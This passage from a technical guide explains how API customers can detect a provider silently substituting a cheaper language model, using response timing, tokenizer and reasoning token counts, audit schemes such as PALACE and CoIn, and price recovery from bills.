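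They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. At 7 of those 8, one customer's prompt could speed up a response to a customer in a different organisation. At least 5 providers made changes after hearing of the results, so the list is out of date. Where customers share a cache, a prompt that is new to the person timing the service, such as a question from a public test, may already be cached because somebody else sent it.

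Caching shortens start-up but doesn't change output speed. In the example, even a cache that removed A's start-up would only reduce the time to the first visible token from 10.8 to 10 seconds, still far longer than B's 1.2. But with reasoning switched off, A would start writing after 0.8 seconds and B after 0.4, so a cache that halved A's start-up would make it look the same as B on this measure.

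Starting every probe with a fresh random string of fixed length prevents cache hits, because these caches match prompts from the beginning. Short prompts also help, since Gu and colleagues found that the timing difference from caching was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and shrank to nothing as prompts became shorter. The usage record, which lists cached input, is another check and sometimes a better one than response time. DeepSeek's records confirmed that the repeated prompts had hit its cache, yet Gu and colleagues could find no difference in its response times.

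Copying their whole procedure would be expensive on a large model. A test with 25 repeats used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the cheap chat models they chose. At A's price of $10 per million, the same test would cost about $340 before any discount for cached input.

### Load, batching and hardware

A provider can serve more customers on one machine by making each of them wait a little longer for every token. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), from the chip and AI newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported that DeepSeek V3 could produce about 1,300 to 2,300 tokens per second on each H200 GPU while every customer received 20 per second, enough for 65 to 115 customers at once. On the day of its release, the larger DeepSeek V4 produced about 150 tokens per second per GPU at the same speed per customer, enough for seven. The analysts expected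 better software to improve this considerably within weeks. A provider could use such a gain to answer faster, and a customer might then see a jump in speed with no change of model.

Hardware can affect response time more than the model does. When Alhazbi and colleagues moved their small models from the GPU to a CPU, the time per token rose roughly tenfold, whereas the fastest and slowest models on the GPU differed by a factor of about three. A single endpoint may also use mixed hardware. Gu and colleagues noticed that some slow responses from an OpenAI model had slightly different numerical results, and thought different types of GPU might be the cause.

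To check for load, the customer can repeat the same probes through the day and night and compare the times with those from the reference endpoint. Load tends to lengthen all the times by amounts that vary with demand, while a switch of model creates a separate group of times. Because load slows responses, faster answers at the busiest hours are more suspicious, although a provider may add machines at those times. A hardware change is harder to rule out, because a permanent move to faster machines looks like a permanent move to a faster model in every timing measurement. The customer needs the token counts to distinguish the two.

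### Speculative decoding

Some methods of generating text make a model's speed depend on what it is writing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all together, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and the process starts again from there. On predictable text it accepts most of the draft and the answer comes quickly. On difficult text it rejects more and the answer comes more slowly. This isn't substitution, because the large model checks every token even though a small model takes part in every response.

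Carlini and Nasr looked for the effect in three releases of GPT-4 by timing the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 release took equally long on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the full release of April 2024 was twice as fast on them. They could not see which method OpenAI used. A and B also differ in output speed by a factor of two, so a customer who compared easy probes of one service with hard probes of another could mistake A for B.

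Using the same prompts for both services removes most of the problem. Comparing easy and hard prompts within one service provides a further check. If B has replaced A, both kinds should be faster than at the reference endpoint. If only the easy ones are faster, speculative decoding and a router that sends easy requests to a small model are both likely reasons. Changes of pace within a single answer can help to distinguish the two causes. When Carlini and Nasr asked for the first 50 numbers in order, the tokens arrived evenly until about the fiftieth, then in a repeating pattern of one delayed token followed by two very fast ones. A router that picks one model for the whole answer would not normally cause such a change partway through.

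Quantization speeds up easy and hard text alike, according to Carlini and Nasr's comparison of methods. A uniform speedup is therefore consistent with both new hardware and a quantized copy of A, and only the quantized copy would be a substitution. The prompt token count would be the same in both cases.

### Paid speed tiers

Kan and colleagues distinguish fast modes like Anthropic's, which offer a rough multiple of the normal speed, from priority tiers, where the provider commits more firmly to a speed, such as more than 50 tokens per second over 99% of the time. They attribute the gains to smaller batches, a priority queue or a change in reasoning depth, with the underlying model unchanged. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark for speed, but it is a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-5.3, and it runs on Cerebras chips.

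The main risk in a test is comparing endpoints on different service tiers, such as a reference endpoint on the standard tier and a gateway that buys priority service. The customer should record the tier requested in every probe and, where the response reports it, the tier used. The charge can also help identify the tier. In April 2026, OpenAI's priority tier for GPT-5.5 cost 2.5 times the standard rate, so an unexpectedly fast and expensive response would fit priority service better than a switch to a cheaper model.

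### Retries and stalls at a gateway

A gateway may try a request several times before one attempt succeeds, and the customer may receive only the successful response. Retries can also cause further failures. In Pandey and Singh's test with a simulated provider, a brief fault hit 100 programs at once, and all of them retried after the same fixed interval. Together they exceeded the provider's rate limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual fix is to lengthen the wait after each failure and add a random amount to it.

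A fixed retry interval can add a second peak to the histogram even when the same model answers every request. If some requests to A fail immediately and the gateway retries them one second later, the second peak appears one second to the right of the first. The extra time all falls before the first token, so the output speed stays at 60 tokens per second. If the gateway gives up on A and passes the request to B, the early delay may hide B's quick start, as in the last row of the table, but the text then arrives at 120 tokens per second.

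Faults inside the gateway can also interrupt the text. Pandey and Singh describe one in which a routine health check blocked every other request while it waited for a database. Such checks may run every ten seconds or so, and each one would then pause every answer in progress. The customer can recognise this fault by sending several probes at once, since a stall in the gateway interrupts them all at the same moment. Dividing tokens by total writing time would include these pauses and make the model look slower than it is. The median gap between pieces of text arriving is a safer measure, provided that the pieces contain similar numbers of tokens.

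## Reading reported token counts

Token counts can distinguish cases with similar timing, such as model A doing little reasoning and model B running on a busy machine. However, the provider compiles these counts, and the customer can't check them all equally well. Anyone with the prompt can count its tokens, but the reasoning is hidden, so its token count is much harder to verify.

### The tokenizer test

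The same text always produces the same count under the same tokenizer. If a prompt that should count as 1,000 tokens is reported as 1,080, that one probe is enough to show the customer that something is different. The extra 80 tokens could come from B's tokenizer, from instructions that a gateway added to the prompt, or from a false report.

Reported token counts are normally a few tokens higher than the count for the text alone. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor measured the extra tokens on GPT-4.1 mini by adding and deleting messages. The request had two messages, with 9 and 10 tokens of text. Deleting the first lowered the reported count by 13 and deleting the second lowered it by 14, so each message carried 4 tokens of formatting. Together, the two messages accounted for 27 of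 the 30 reported tokens. The other 3 came with every call and marked the start of the model's reply. On o4-mini, what seems to be the same request counted as 29 tokens. A small change in formatting explains that one-token difference better than a change of tokenizer does.

OpenAI confirms that its input counts include tokens for message roles and boundaries, which a customer who counts only the text will leave out. It also offers a counting service that takes the same request and returns the number of tokens the model would receive. A customer who buys through a gateway can compare that number with the gateway's usage record.

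Finding where 80 extra tokens came from requires several test strings rather than a single prompt. The table extends the example with invented counts for prose and code.

| Test string | A's own count | A with 80 tokens of added text | B's tokenizer | A's count raised by 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompt | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Example prompt, twice over | 2,000 | 2,080 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
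| English prose | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,030 | 1,080 |
| Computer code | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,170 | 1,080 |
| Random letters with spaces | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,000 | 1,080 |

Added text produces a fixed offset of 80 tokens, however long the string is. With a different tokenizer, the difference grows with the string's length and varies with the kind of text. If someone has inflated the reported counts by a fixed percentage, the difference also grows with length, but the percentage is the same for prose and code, which would be strange for a real tokenizer. Common tokenizers count each letter in the random-letter string as one token, so any excess there must come from something other than the tokenizer. The customer can measure the offset on that string and subtract it from the other rows. The probes should leave out tools and images, which add tokens of their own.

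Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, and how much its token counts differ from those of Opus 4.6 depends on the kind of text. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reported measurements by the developer Abhishek Ray, who found that Opus 4.7 used an average of 1.325 times as many tokens for real Claude Code material, 1.445 times as many for a file of project instructions and 1.47 times as many for technical documentation. If a gateway sold Opus 4.7 but served Opus 4.6, a technical document that should count as 14,700 tokens would count as about 10,000. But the range of ratios in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* starts at 1.0, so some texts would give almost the same count on both models. The customer should first try candidate strings on both models and keep those whose counts differ most.

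The test fails when both models use the same tokenizer, as a quantized copy and its original do. Separate models can also share one. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to its tokenizer library, lists the same encoding for the older Codex models and two text models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Even different encodings can be hard to distinguish. According to the guide, that encoding and GPT-3's usually give the same tokens for anything other than code, so a customer who tested them with English prose would probably have found no difference.

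### A drop in cached tokens

The usage record also shows how many input tokens came from a cache. According to another OpenAI forum thread, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, the input total includes these tokens, and the API also reports them separately. In a long conversation, most of the input is usually cached because each turn repeats everything before it.

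A model can't use another model's cached results. If B takes over a conversation from A, B has to process it from the beginning, and the cached token count falls to zero.

Caches also expire, and a request may reach a machine that doesn't hold the right cache. The next turn helps distinguish these cases. Suppose A has just answered a turn with 20,000 input tokens, and each new turn adds 500. The table assumes the provider caches each full prompt but not the reply.

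| What happens at the next turn | Next turn | Turn after that |
|---|---|---|
| A answers as usual | 20,500 input, 20,000 cached | 21,000 input, 20,500 cached |
| A's cache has expired | 20,500 input, 0 cached | 21,000 input, 20,500 cached |
| A answers once from another machine | 20,500 input, 0 cached | 21,000 input, 20,000 cached |
| B answers once | 22,140 input, 0 cached | 21,000 input, 20,000 cached |
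| B answers from then on | 22,140 input, 0 cached | 22,680 input, 22,140 cached |

After B answers a single turn, A's cache remains but lacks the 500 tokens that A never processed. An expired cache does not leave this gap, because A processes the whole prompt again. Sending a turn to another machine does leave it, and only the input total distinguishes this from a switch to B. If A and B shared a tokenizer, those two rows would be identical. The cached count would then be weak evidence by itself, but a reason to check the output speed on that turn.

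Switching between some OpenAI models could also lower the input token count. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in their context by default, but models from another family can't reuse it and the API leaves it out. If the input count includes that reasoning, the count should fall when a conversation moves from GPT-5.6 to GPT-5.5, even though the visible text is the same.

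### Zero, non-zero and everything between

The simplest check is whether the reasoning token count is zero. In the forum thread on token discrepancies, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a haiku with 0 reasoning tokens, whereas o4-mini at low effort used 192. A customer who pays for a reasoning model and repeatedly gets zeros on difficult problems has good reason to suspect a switch. A zero on an easy problem is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's current models adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the problem.

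Setting the effort to "none" provides a more precise test. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request with this setting. If a gateway accepts such a request for GPT-6.2 Astra, it may have removed the setting before passing the request on, in which case Astra would reason as usual. If the response to a hard problem reports zero reasoning tokens, however, that would suggest another model answered.

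When both models reason, the customer has to compare distributions of token counts. The customer sends the same prompt many times to the suspect service and to the reference endpoint, with the same effort setting, and draws a histogram of the counts for each. If A's counts run from 200 to 1,200 and B's stay below 200, a service that routes some requests to B will show an extra group at the low end. The average would hide this group, as it does with response times. If one request in ten goes to B, 50 probes would include about five answers from B, with about a 0.5% chance of including none.

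The customer also needs to rule out changes in how A runs. Several OpenAI models have a "pro" mode that raises the counts because it does more work on each request and bills for all of it. A provider can also change the default settings. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026), an article on yage.ai, attributes a decline in Claude's performance in April 2026 to Anthropic changing the defaults for adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to reason.

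The length of the encrypted reasoning may provide a rough check on the reported number of reasoning tokens. When the customer chooses not to have responses stored, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form so that the customer can send it back with the next turn. The customer can't read it but can measure its length, which should rise with the number of reasoning tokens unless OpenAI pads or compresses the text. Responses whose encrypted reasoning is unusually long or short for the reported count would be worth examining.

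### Counts in steps of 64

Three published reasoning counts for OpenAI's o4-mini are all multiples of 64. The forum thread reports 192 twice, once for the haiku and once for "Hello, world!". *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a usage record with 2,624. If every remainder were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in 262,000 times, so o4-mini probably either reasoned in steps of 64 tokens or had its counts rounded to multiples of 64.

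OpenAI's guide describes the figure as the exact number of reasoning tokens, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a model that stopped reasoning only at multiples of 64 tokens would have exact counts that looked rounded. The "Hello, world!" record lists 214 output tokens, 192 of them for reasoning, which leaves 22 for an answer that the poster counted as 4. Some of the other 18 could be reasoning tokens lost in rounding. OpenAI also says that output totals include formatting tokens that the record doesn't necessarily itemise, and that the total can exceed the visible text even when the reasoning count is zero.

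The pattern doesn't hold for all models or all responses. When the same forum contributor capped o4-mini's output at 1,100 tokens, the model used all 1,100 on reasoning and returned no answer, and 1,100 isn't a multiple of 64. Chen and colleagues recorded a count of 461 for GPT-5.2, which isn't a multiple of 64 either. Responses that hit a cap should stay out of the histogram, because their counts reflect only the customer's limit.

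Rounding counts to multiples of 64 would have little effect on the test for B. Model A's 600 reasoning tokens might appear as 576 or 640, and B's 100 as 64 or 128. The rounding would matter more for two models whose counts differ by only a few dozen tokens.

### The 516-token peak in GPT-5.5

In late June 2026 a developer with the username vguptaa45 filed issue 30364 in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens*, the developer had examined local records of 390,195 responses from 865 sessions. The reasoning token count was exactly 516 in 3,363 of the responses, and there were also peaks at 1,034 and 1,552.

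The rate was 44.0% for GPT-5.5, 19.8% for GPT-5.4, 0.34% for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-5.3-Codex. These are probably shares of the responses that used at least 516 reasoning tokens, because 3,363 is less than 1% of all the responses. By month, the rate rose from 0.11% in February to 4.25% in April and 53.30% in May, then fell to 35.84% in June. If the monthly figures cover every model, some of the rise may have occurred because the developer switched to GPT-5.5.

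A user called nsingh2 then ran one hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at exactly 516 tokens and gave wrong answers. The other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were all correct. If token count were unrelated to correctness, the four wrong answers would fall on those four runs only once in 210 times. The test is small, but it makes a reporting error unlikely. More likely, something was cutting the reasoning short or the model was stopping early.

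Users suggested that OpenAI's system divided the reasoning budget into fixed tiers and gave the lowest tier to tasks it classified as easy. They noted that the peaks were close to 512, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens. The peaks are actually at 516, 1,034 and 1,552, exactly 518 apart (518k − 2 for k = 1, 2 and 3). This regular spacing suggests that reasoning happens in blocks of fixed size, with the peaks at the ends of blocks, but it doesn't explain why so many responses end there.

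Several causes would produce the same records. GPT-5.5 could have learned in training to stop at the end of a block, or OpenAI's serving software could have stopped it. A router could have sent some requests to a cheaper configuration, or to a smaller model with the same tokenizer. Codex could have sent a different effort setting in some sessions, but that would not easily explain why ten runs of one problem split into two groups. Some users found that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt restored the longer reasoning. The article takes this as confirmation that a budget system misjudged the difficulty, but the phrase could equally have affected the model itself or a router.

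The developer was more careful than the article and did not claim to have proved hidden truncation. As of July 9, OpenAI had not given an official cause. A histogram of reasoning counts can mislead a customer looking for model B, because two well-separated groups, one with much worse answers, can appear under a single model name without any evidence of a second model. Comparing the output speed of the short and long runs would have been a useful next step, since a smaller model would probably have generated text faster.

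### Errors in the usage record

A missing count is easy to misread as zero. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* lists two names for the input count, "prompt_tokens" in one interface and "input_tokens" in the other, so a program that looks for the wrong name finds nothing. A streamed response that breaks off early may also lack a usage record, even though the provider's machine has done work.

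Translation between providers' formats can also lose the reasoning count. In *Có gì đó không đúng khi tính toán tokens_total*, hung_hoang_dinh reported using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash through OpenAI's software library and getting a total much larger than the prompt and completion tokens combined. The completion count probably left out the reasoning tokens. If so, the customer can recover them by subtraction. If A's record showed 1,000 prompt tokens, 300 completion tokens and a total of 1,900, the missing 600 would be reasoning tokens.

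In July 2026, Ben_B and dogleg (2026) reported output counts many times larger than the models could have generated, in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Ben_B runs ChessBench, where language models play chess against each other, and each request asks for a single move. One response from GPT-5.6 Terra consisted of the four characters "d1d4". Its record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens, although the request had capped output at 128,000.

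The other user, dogleg, reproduced the problem on GPT-5.6 Luna with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The model stopped at exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens without writing an answer, but the record listed 273,250 output tokens. This is the strongest evidence in the thread that the larger figure is wrong, because the cap would have stopped Luna long before it generated 273,250 tokens.

Ben_B's explanation is that the software adds a running total where it should add only the new tokens. GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in several items, and after each one the software seems to add the tokens from all the reasoning so far. When the response is complete, the software also adds the correct output count. Ben_B estimated that each item has about 512 tokens, which gave the right number of items for 80% of the calls. Ben_B's formula, which assumes items of equal size, predicted the output counts with a median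 error of 2.6%.

The spacing of the GPT-5.5 peaks gives a closer fit. One of Ben_B's responses had 1,841 reasoning tokens in four items. If the first three items ended at 516, 1,034 and 1,552 tokens, the four running totals would add up to 4,943. Adding the 1,841 reasoning tokens again gives 6,784, which is 10 fewer than the 6,794 listed in the record. Those 10 tokens would be the four-character move and its formatting.

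The same calculation works for all twelve responses whose figures the two users published in enough detail. It leaves 10 tokens for each four-character move, 8 for the two-character move "e4", and none for the response that stopped before answering. This supports Ben_B's account of how the error arises. It also links the two cases, because the blocks in GPT-5.6 end at the same counts where GPT-5.5's reasoning often stopped. Two of the twelve GPT-5.6 responses, with 3,624 and 18,128 reasoning tokens, also stopped exactly at the end of a block. The cause of the stopping is still unknown, but 516 now looks like the length of one complete block in OpenAI's system.

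Ben_B found that the charges were based on the inflated counts and came to about $320 over two days instead of roughly $36. An OpenAI employee initially asked both users for request identifiers and passed the case to a specialised support team, without saying whether their diagnosis was right.

A reader could easily mistake this error for a change of model. In Ben_B's records, the ratio of output tokens to reasoning tokens was about 1 for GPT-5.5, but the median ratio was 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio was about 2 for o1, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 nano, which is what the same error would produce with a single reasoning item. For o4-mini it was 1.01 in May and 2.01 in July, but Ben_B had changed some request options in between and could not tell whether they caused the increase.

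Before comparing models, the customer should check that the numbers in each record are consistent. The output count shouldn't exceed the cap, and it should be close to the reasoning tokens plus the tokens in the visible answer. If only the output total is wrong, as seems to be the case here, the customer can still use the reasoning count.

### Predicting the hidden length with PALACE

These checks can't catch a provider that reports a false but consistent reasoning count. Wang and colleagues' system, PALACE, uses a prompt and its visible answer to estimate how many reasoning tokens the model generated. A large gap between this estimate and the provider's figure is a warning that the figure may be false.

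PALACE uses a small language model with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Training begins with general questions whose reasoning lengths are known. The model then trains on one subject at a time, such as mathematics or medicine, and estimates the reasoning length of each example several times. Each estimate scores 1 minus its relative error, with a minimum of zero. If the true length is 600 tokens, an estimate of 450 scores 0.75. Training reinforces estimates that score above the average for their example. In use, a classifier identifies the subject of the prompt and loads the version trained on that subject.

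A prediction counted as correct if it came within 33% of the true length, which for A's 600 tokens means between about 400 and 800. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 88% of predictions were correct on general questions, but only 64% in mathematics, 60% in medicine and 58% in programming. Errors partly cancelled out over many requests, so the predicted total was off by about 5% for general questions, 7% for mathematics, 8% for programming and 17% for medicine.

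A much simpler predictor, which used only the lengths of the prompt and answer, predicted the totals more accurately, with errors of 1% to 2%. It did poorly on individual responses, and Wang and colleagues think it had memorised the average length in each dataset. That would make it unreliable for a customer whose questions were harder or easier than those in the training data. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has captured what determines the length of the reasoning.

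Wang and colleagues designed PALACE to detect overcharging, but it could in principle help to detect a switch. If PALACE had been trained on A's answers and predicted 600 tokens, a reported count of 100 would stand out. But at 64% accuracy, around 32 of 90 genuine answers from A would fall outside the 33% margin, and these false alarms would outnumber the ten answers from B. The customer would have to look for much larger errors, and even those can occur without a switch. In nsingh2's test, the same problem took either 516 tokens or more than 6,000, so no single prediction could have been close to both.

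PALACE also needs the provider's help, because it must be trained on full reasoning from the model under audit, which only the provider has. Wang and colleagues would require providers to release verified samples, which a provider under suspicion has little reason to do honestly. Their tests used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, both openly available. Accuracy could be quite different on a commercial model with hidden reasoning.

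### Verifying the count with CoIn

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger check but requires more of the provider, which must commit to its hidden reasoning tokens in a form that an independent auditor can sample without reading the whole text.

The provider first divides the reasoning into blocks. It then runs an embedding model, chosen by the auditor, that turns text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning. Each token's fingerprint combines the numbers for that token with the numbers for its block. The provider passes every fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that is practically impossible to forge, and then hashes the codes in pairs until only one is left. The codes form a Merkle tree, and the last one is its root. The provider sends the root to the auditor and can't alter any fingerprint afterwards without changing the root.

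When a customer questions a count, the auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints and the neighbouring codes needed to rebuild the path from each fingerprint to the root. If the rebuilt root matches the original, the fingerprint was in the tree from the start. A provider that claims 900 reasoning tokens but generated only 600 would have no valid fingerprints for the other 300.

The provider could still make up tokens by adding random words or text copied from elsewhere. CoIn's second part therefore uses two small classifiers, one to check whether sampled tokens belong in their block and the other to check whether the block is relevant to the visible answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. If these fail, it checks more blocks until one check succeeds, and it flags the provider only if it runs out of blocks first.

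In tests on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, CoIn caught up to 94.7% of attempts to inflate the count with filler, while exposing less than 4% of the tokens. It did worse when the inflation was small, detecting it 40.1% of the time when 10% of the tokens were fake. Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with CoIn's, say that CoIn fails to identify repeated fragments of real reasoning, and that cryptographic checks offer little assurance when the provider controls all their inputs.

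Unlike PALACE, CoIn requires the provider's cooperation on every audited response. The provider has to compute the fingerprints, build the tree and answer the auditor's requests, and customers can't force it to. CoIn also verifies the amount of reasoning, but not which model did it. If B answered in place of A and the provider truthfully committed to B's 100 reasoning tokens, the response should pass the audit.

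## Working back from the bill to a price

A customer who has the charge and the token counts can work out the price per token and compare it with the published prices of models A and B to see which price list the provider applied. The provider's billing rule determines whether that list belongs to the model that answered. Discounts and surcharges can also make one model's prices look like another's.

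### The charge formula

For a text request without paid tools, the charge usually has three parts:

charge = uncached input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Output includes the reasoning tokens. Some providers add a fourth charge for storing a prompt in the cache. Anthropic, for example, charges 1.25 times the input price to store it for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour.

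The example has no cached input, so A's charge is $0.010 for 1,000 input tokens plus $0.045 for 900 output tokens.

| Response | Input charge | Output charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at A's prices | $0.0100 | $0.0450 | $0.0550 |
| B at B's prices | $0.0022 | $0.0040 | $0.0062 |
| B at A's prices | $0.0108 | $0.0200 | $0.0308 |
| A with 100 reasoning tokens | $0.0100 | $0.0200 | $0.0300 |

When each model is billed at its own price, A costs about nine times as much as B. A's price per token is 5 times B's, and A uses 1.8 times as many tokens.

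B's answer is therefore 44% cheaper than A's even when the provider charges A's prices for it. But A would cost about the same if it reasoned less. The last two totals differ by only $0.0008, the price of the 80 extra tokens B's tokenizer counts in the prompt. A cheaper request may therefore reflect only less reasoning, but a change in the price per token means the provider used a different price list.

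### Recovering the prices

A single total isn't enough to work out both the input price and the output price. For example, a charge of $0.0308 for 1,080 input tokens and 400 output tokens is consistent with prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but also with $15 and $36.50.

The customer can solve this by sending two workloads with different ratios of input to output. Suppose a long document with a short summary uses 20,000 input and 500 output tokens and costs $0.045. A short question with a long answer uses 500 input and 2,000 output tokens and costs $0.021. If p is the input price per token and q the output price:

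20,000p + 500q = 0.045

500p + 2,000q = 0.021

Multiplying the upper equation by four and subtracting the lower one leaves 79,500p = 0.159. The input price is therefore $2 per million tokens, and substituting it back gives an output price of $10. These are B's prices. At A's prices, the two workloads would have cost $0.225 and $0.105.

The ratios need to be far apart. If they were equal, the lower equation would only repeat the upper one, and if they were close, a small error in either charge would cause a large error in the prices. A third workload can check the recovered prices. If they don't predict its cost, the bill probably includes something else, such as a cache discount, or B answered only some of the requests.

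A customer who knows the ratio between the input and output prices can work out both from a single response. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model on Anthropic's price list, and also for A and B. The input price is therefore the charge divided by the sum of the input tokens and five times the output tokens. For the $0.0308 response, this is $0.0308 divided by 3,080, or $10 per million tokens.

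Some providers make the algebra unnecessary. OpenAI's *Usage*, a reference page for developers, describes a report that gives an amount of money and a quantity for each line of the bill, so the customer can divide the amount by the quantity to get the price. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has separate meters for each model's input and output. But the provider chooses the label on each line, so if it sold B's answers as A's, they would presumably appear under A's name.

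A cost figure from the customer's own software is weaker evidence than a bill. LiteLLM, a program for calling many providers' models, calculates the cost of Azure's router from the name of the model that answered (LiteLLM, *Azure Model Router*). If that name is wrong, the cost will be wrong in the same way.

### Estimating a routed share

If the provider gives only a total for many requests, the customer can estimate the routed share from the average charge. Suppose the provider bills B's answers at B's prices and the routed share is s:

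average charge = (1 − s) × $0.055 + s × $0.0062

An average of $0.0452 is $0.0098 below A's usual charge. The full difference between A and B is $0.0488, so the routed share is 0.0098 / 0.0488, or 20%.

The same average has other possible explanations. If the provider billed B's answers at A's prices, the average would imply a routed share of about 40%. The average could also arise without any routing, if A answered every request but used 196 fewer reasoning tokens per request on average. The token counts help distinguish these cases.

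| Explanation of the $0.0452 average | Average input tokens | Average output tokens | Cost of those tokens at A's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% routed, B's prices for B | 1,016 | 800 | $0.0502 |
| 40% routed, A's prices for B | 1,032 | 698 | $0.0452 |
| No routing, less reasoning | 1,000 | 704 | $0.0452 |

The bill is lower than the tokens would cost at A's prices only in the top row, where the shortfall is $0.0049 per request. Each answer from B costs $0.0246 less at B's prices than at A's, so B's share of the requests is 0.0049 / 0.0246, which is again 20%.

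This version of the estimate is more reliable because A's answers add nothing to the shortfall, no matter how much A reasoned that day. It still requires a typical token count for B, which the customer can get from disclosed fallbacks or by buying B under its own name. In the other two rows, the price is the same and only the input count differs, so the customer has to rely on the tokenizer test.

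### Four billing rules

The same switch can have quite different effects on the bill, depending on the billing rule. This table shows the example under four rules, with invented blended prices of $6 for input and $30 for output.

| Billing rule | Charge if A answers | Charge if B answers | Does the price per token reveal the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model's price | $0.0550 | $0.0062 | Yes |
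| The requested model's price | $0.0550 | $0.0308 | No |
| One blended price for a router | $0.0330 | $0.0185 | No |
| A flat subscription | None per request | None per request | No |

A provider hiding a switch from A to B would still charge A's prices, so a bill that works out to A's prices is no evidence that A produced the response. A bill that works out to B's prices is much stronger evidence of a switch, because the provider has little reason to charge B's prices for A's output.

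Three products that openly choose among models all use the answering model's price in some form, and none has a single blended price.

Azure's model router is a language model trained to choose which model should answer. Microsoft charges the chosen model's input and output prices plus a markup on input tokens. If the markup were $0.50 per million tokens, A would cost $10.50 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and B would cost $2.50 and $10. The output price would be better for identifying the model because it has no markup. The single-response shortcut would give a slightly wrong answer because output would no longer cost exactly five times as much as input.

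The average charge on Azure also depends on settings the customer controls. Microsoft says that, by default, the router picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within about 1% to 2% of the best for that prompt. A cost-saving mode widens the margin to about 5% to 6%. Customers who choose automatic updates may also get a new set of models, which can change their costs.

OpenRouter adds no fee for its automatic router, so customers pay the selected model's standard rate. The listing in OpenRouter's *Auto Router* shows $0 per million tokens because the price varies, so a program that multiplied tokens by the listed price would calculate a cost of $0 for every answer. The router can also change how much a model reasons, so a cheaper answer may come from the same model at lower effort. On request, OpenRouter lists the candidate models with their reasoning effort and estimated cost, and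 the customer can compare these estimates with the charge.

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has an automatic mode that also bills according to the model it selects. Under Copilot's older billing system, each model has a multiplier that determines how much of the customer's allowance of "premium requests" one request uses, regardless of the number of tokens. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) describes a 10% discount for paying subscribers in automatic mode, so a request to a model with a multiplier of 1 uses 0.9 premium requests. A charge of 0.9 would therefore narrow the selection to models with a multiplier of 1.

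On June 1, 2026, GitHub began replacing this system with charges based on usage. Copilot Pro and Pro+ subscribers who had already paid for a year could keep the old system until their plans ended, as GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) explains. Two customers can therefore send the same request to the same model and get bills in different units.

Subscriptions to chat apps such as ChatGPT and Claude provide no price to recover, because the fee stays the same whichever model answers.

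### What Anthropic charges for a fallback

When an API request falls back to another model after a safety refusal, Anthropic bills each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25, so falling back to it from Fable 5 halves the price per token. Opus 5 costs the same as Opus 4.8, so the price can't be used to tell which of the two answered.

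A fallback can also raise the price. For a million tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 if they are input and $20 if they are output. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallbacks for Opus 5.5. A customer whose request falls back to either of these older models pays 25% more per token. Someone who looked only for unusually low prices would miss this switch.

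The refused attempt may add its own charge. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic charged nothing for a refusal that arrived before any output. It now charges for such refusals if they concern biology, frontier model development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not if they concern cybersecurity. Anthropic introduced these charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and chose categories in which it measures few false alarms. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written.

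Suppose A declines the example prompt before writing anything and B answers it. If the refusal is free, the total is $0.0062. If it is billed, A's 1,000 input tokens add $0.01, for a total of $0.0162.

This can lead the customer to calculate the wrong price. In Anthropic's usage record, the main token counts cover only the attempt that produced the answer, here 1,080 input and 400 output tokens. Applying the single-response shortcut to those counts and the $0.0162 bill gives an input price of about $5.25 per million, which is neither model's price. The customer should use the counts in the list of attempts instead.

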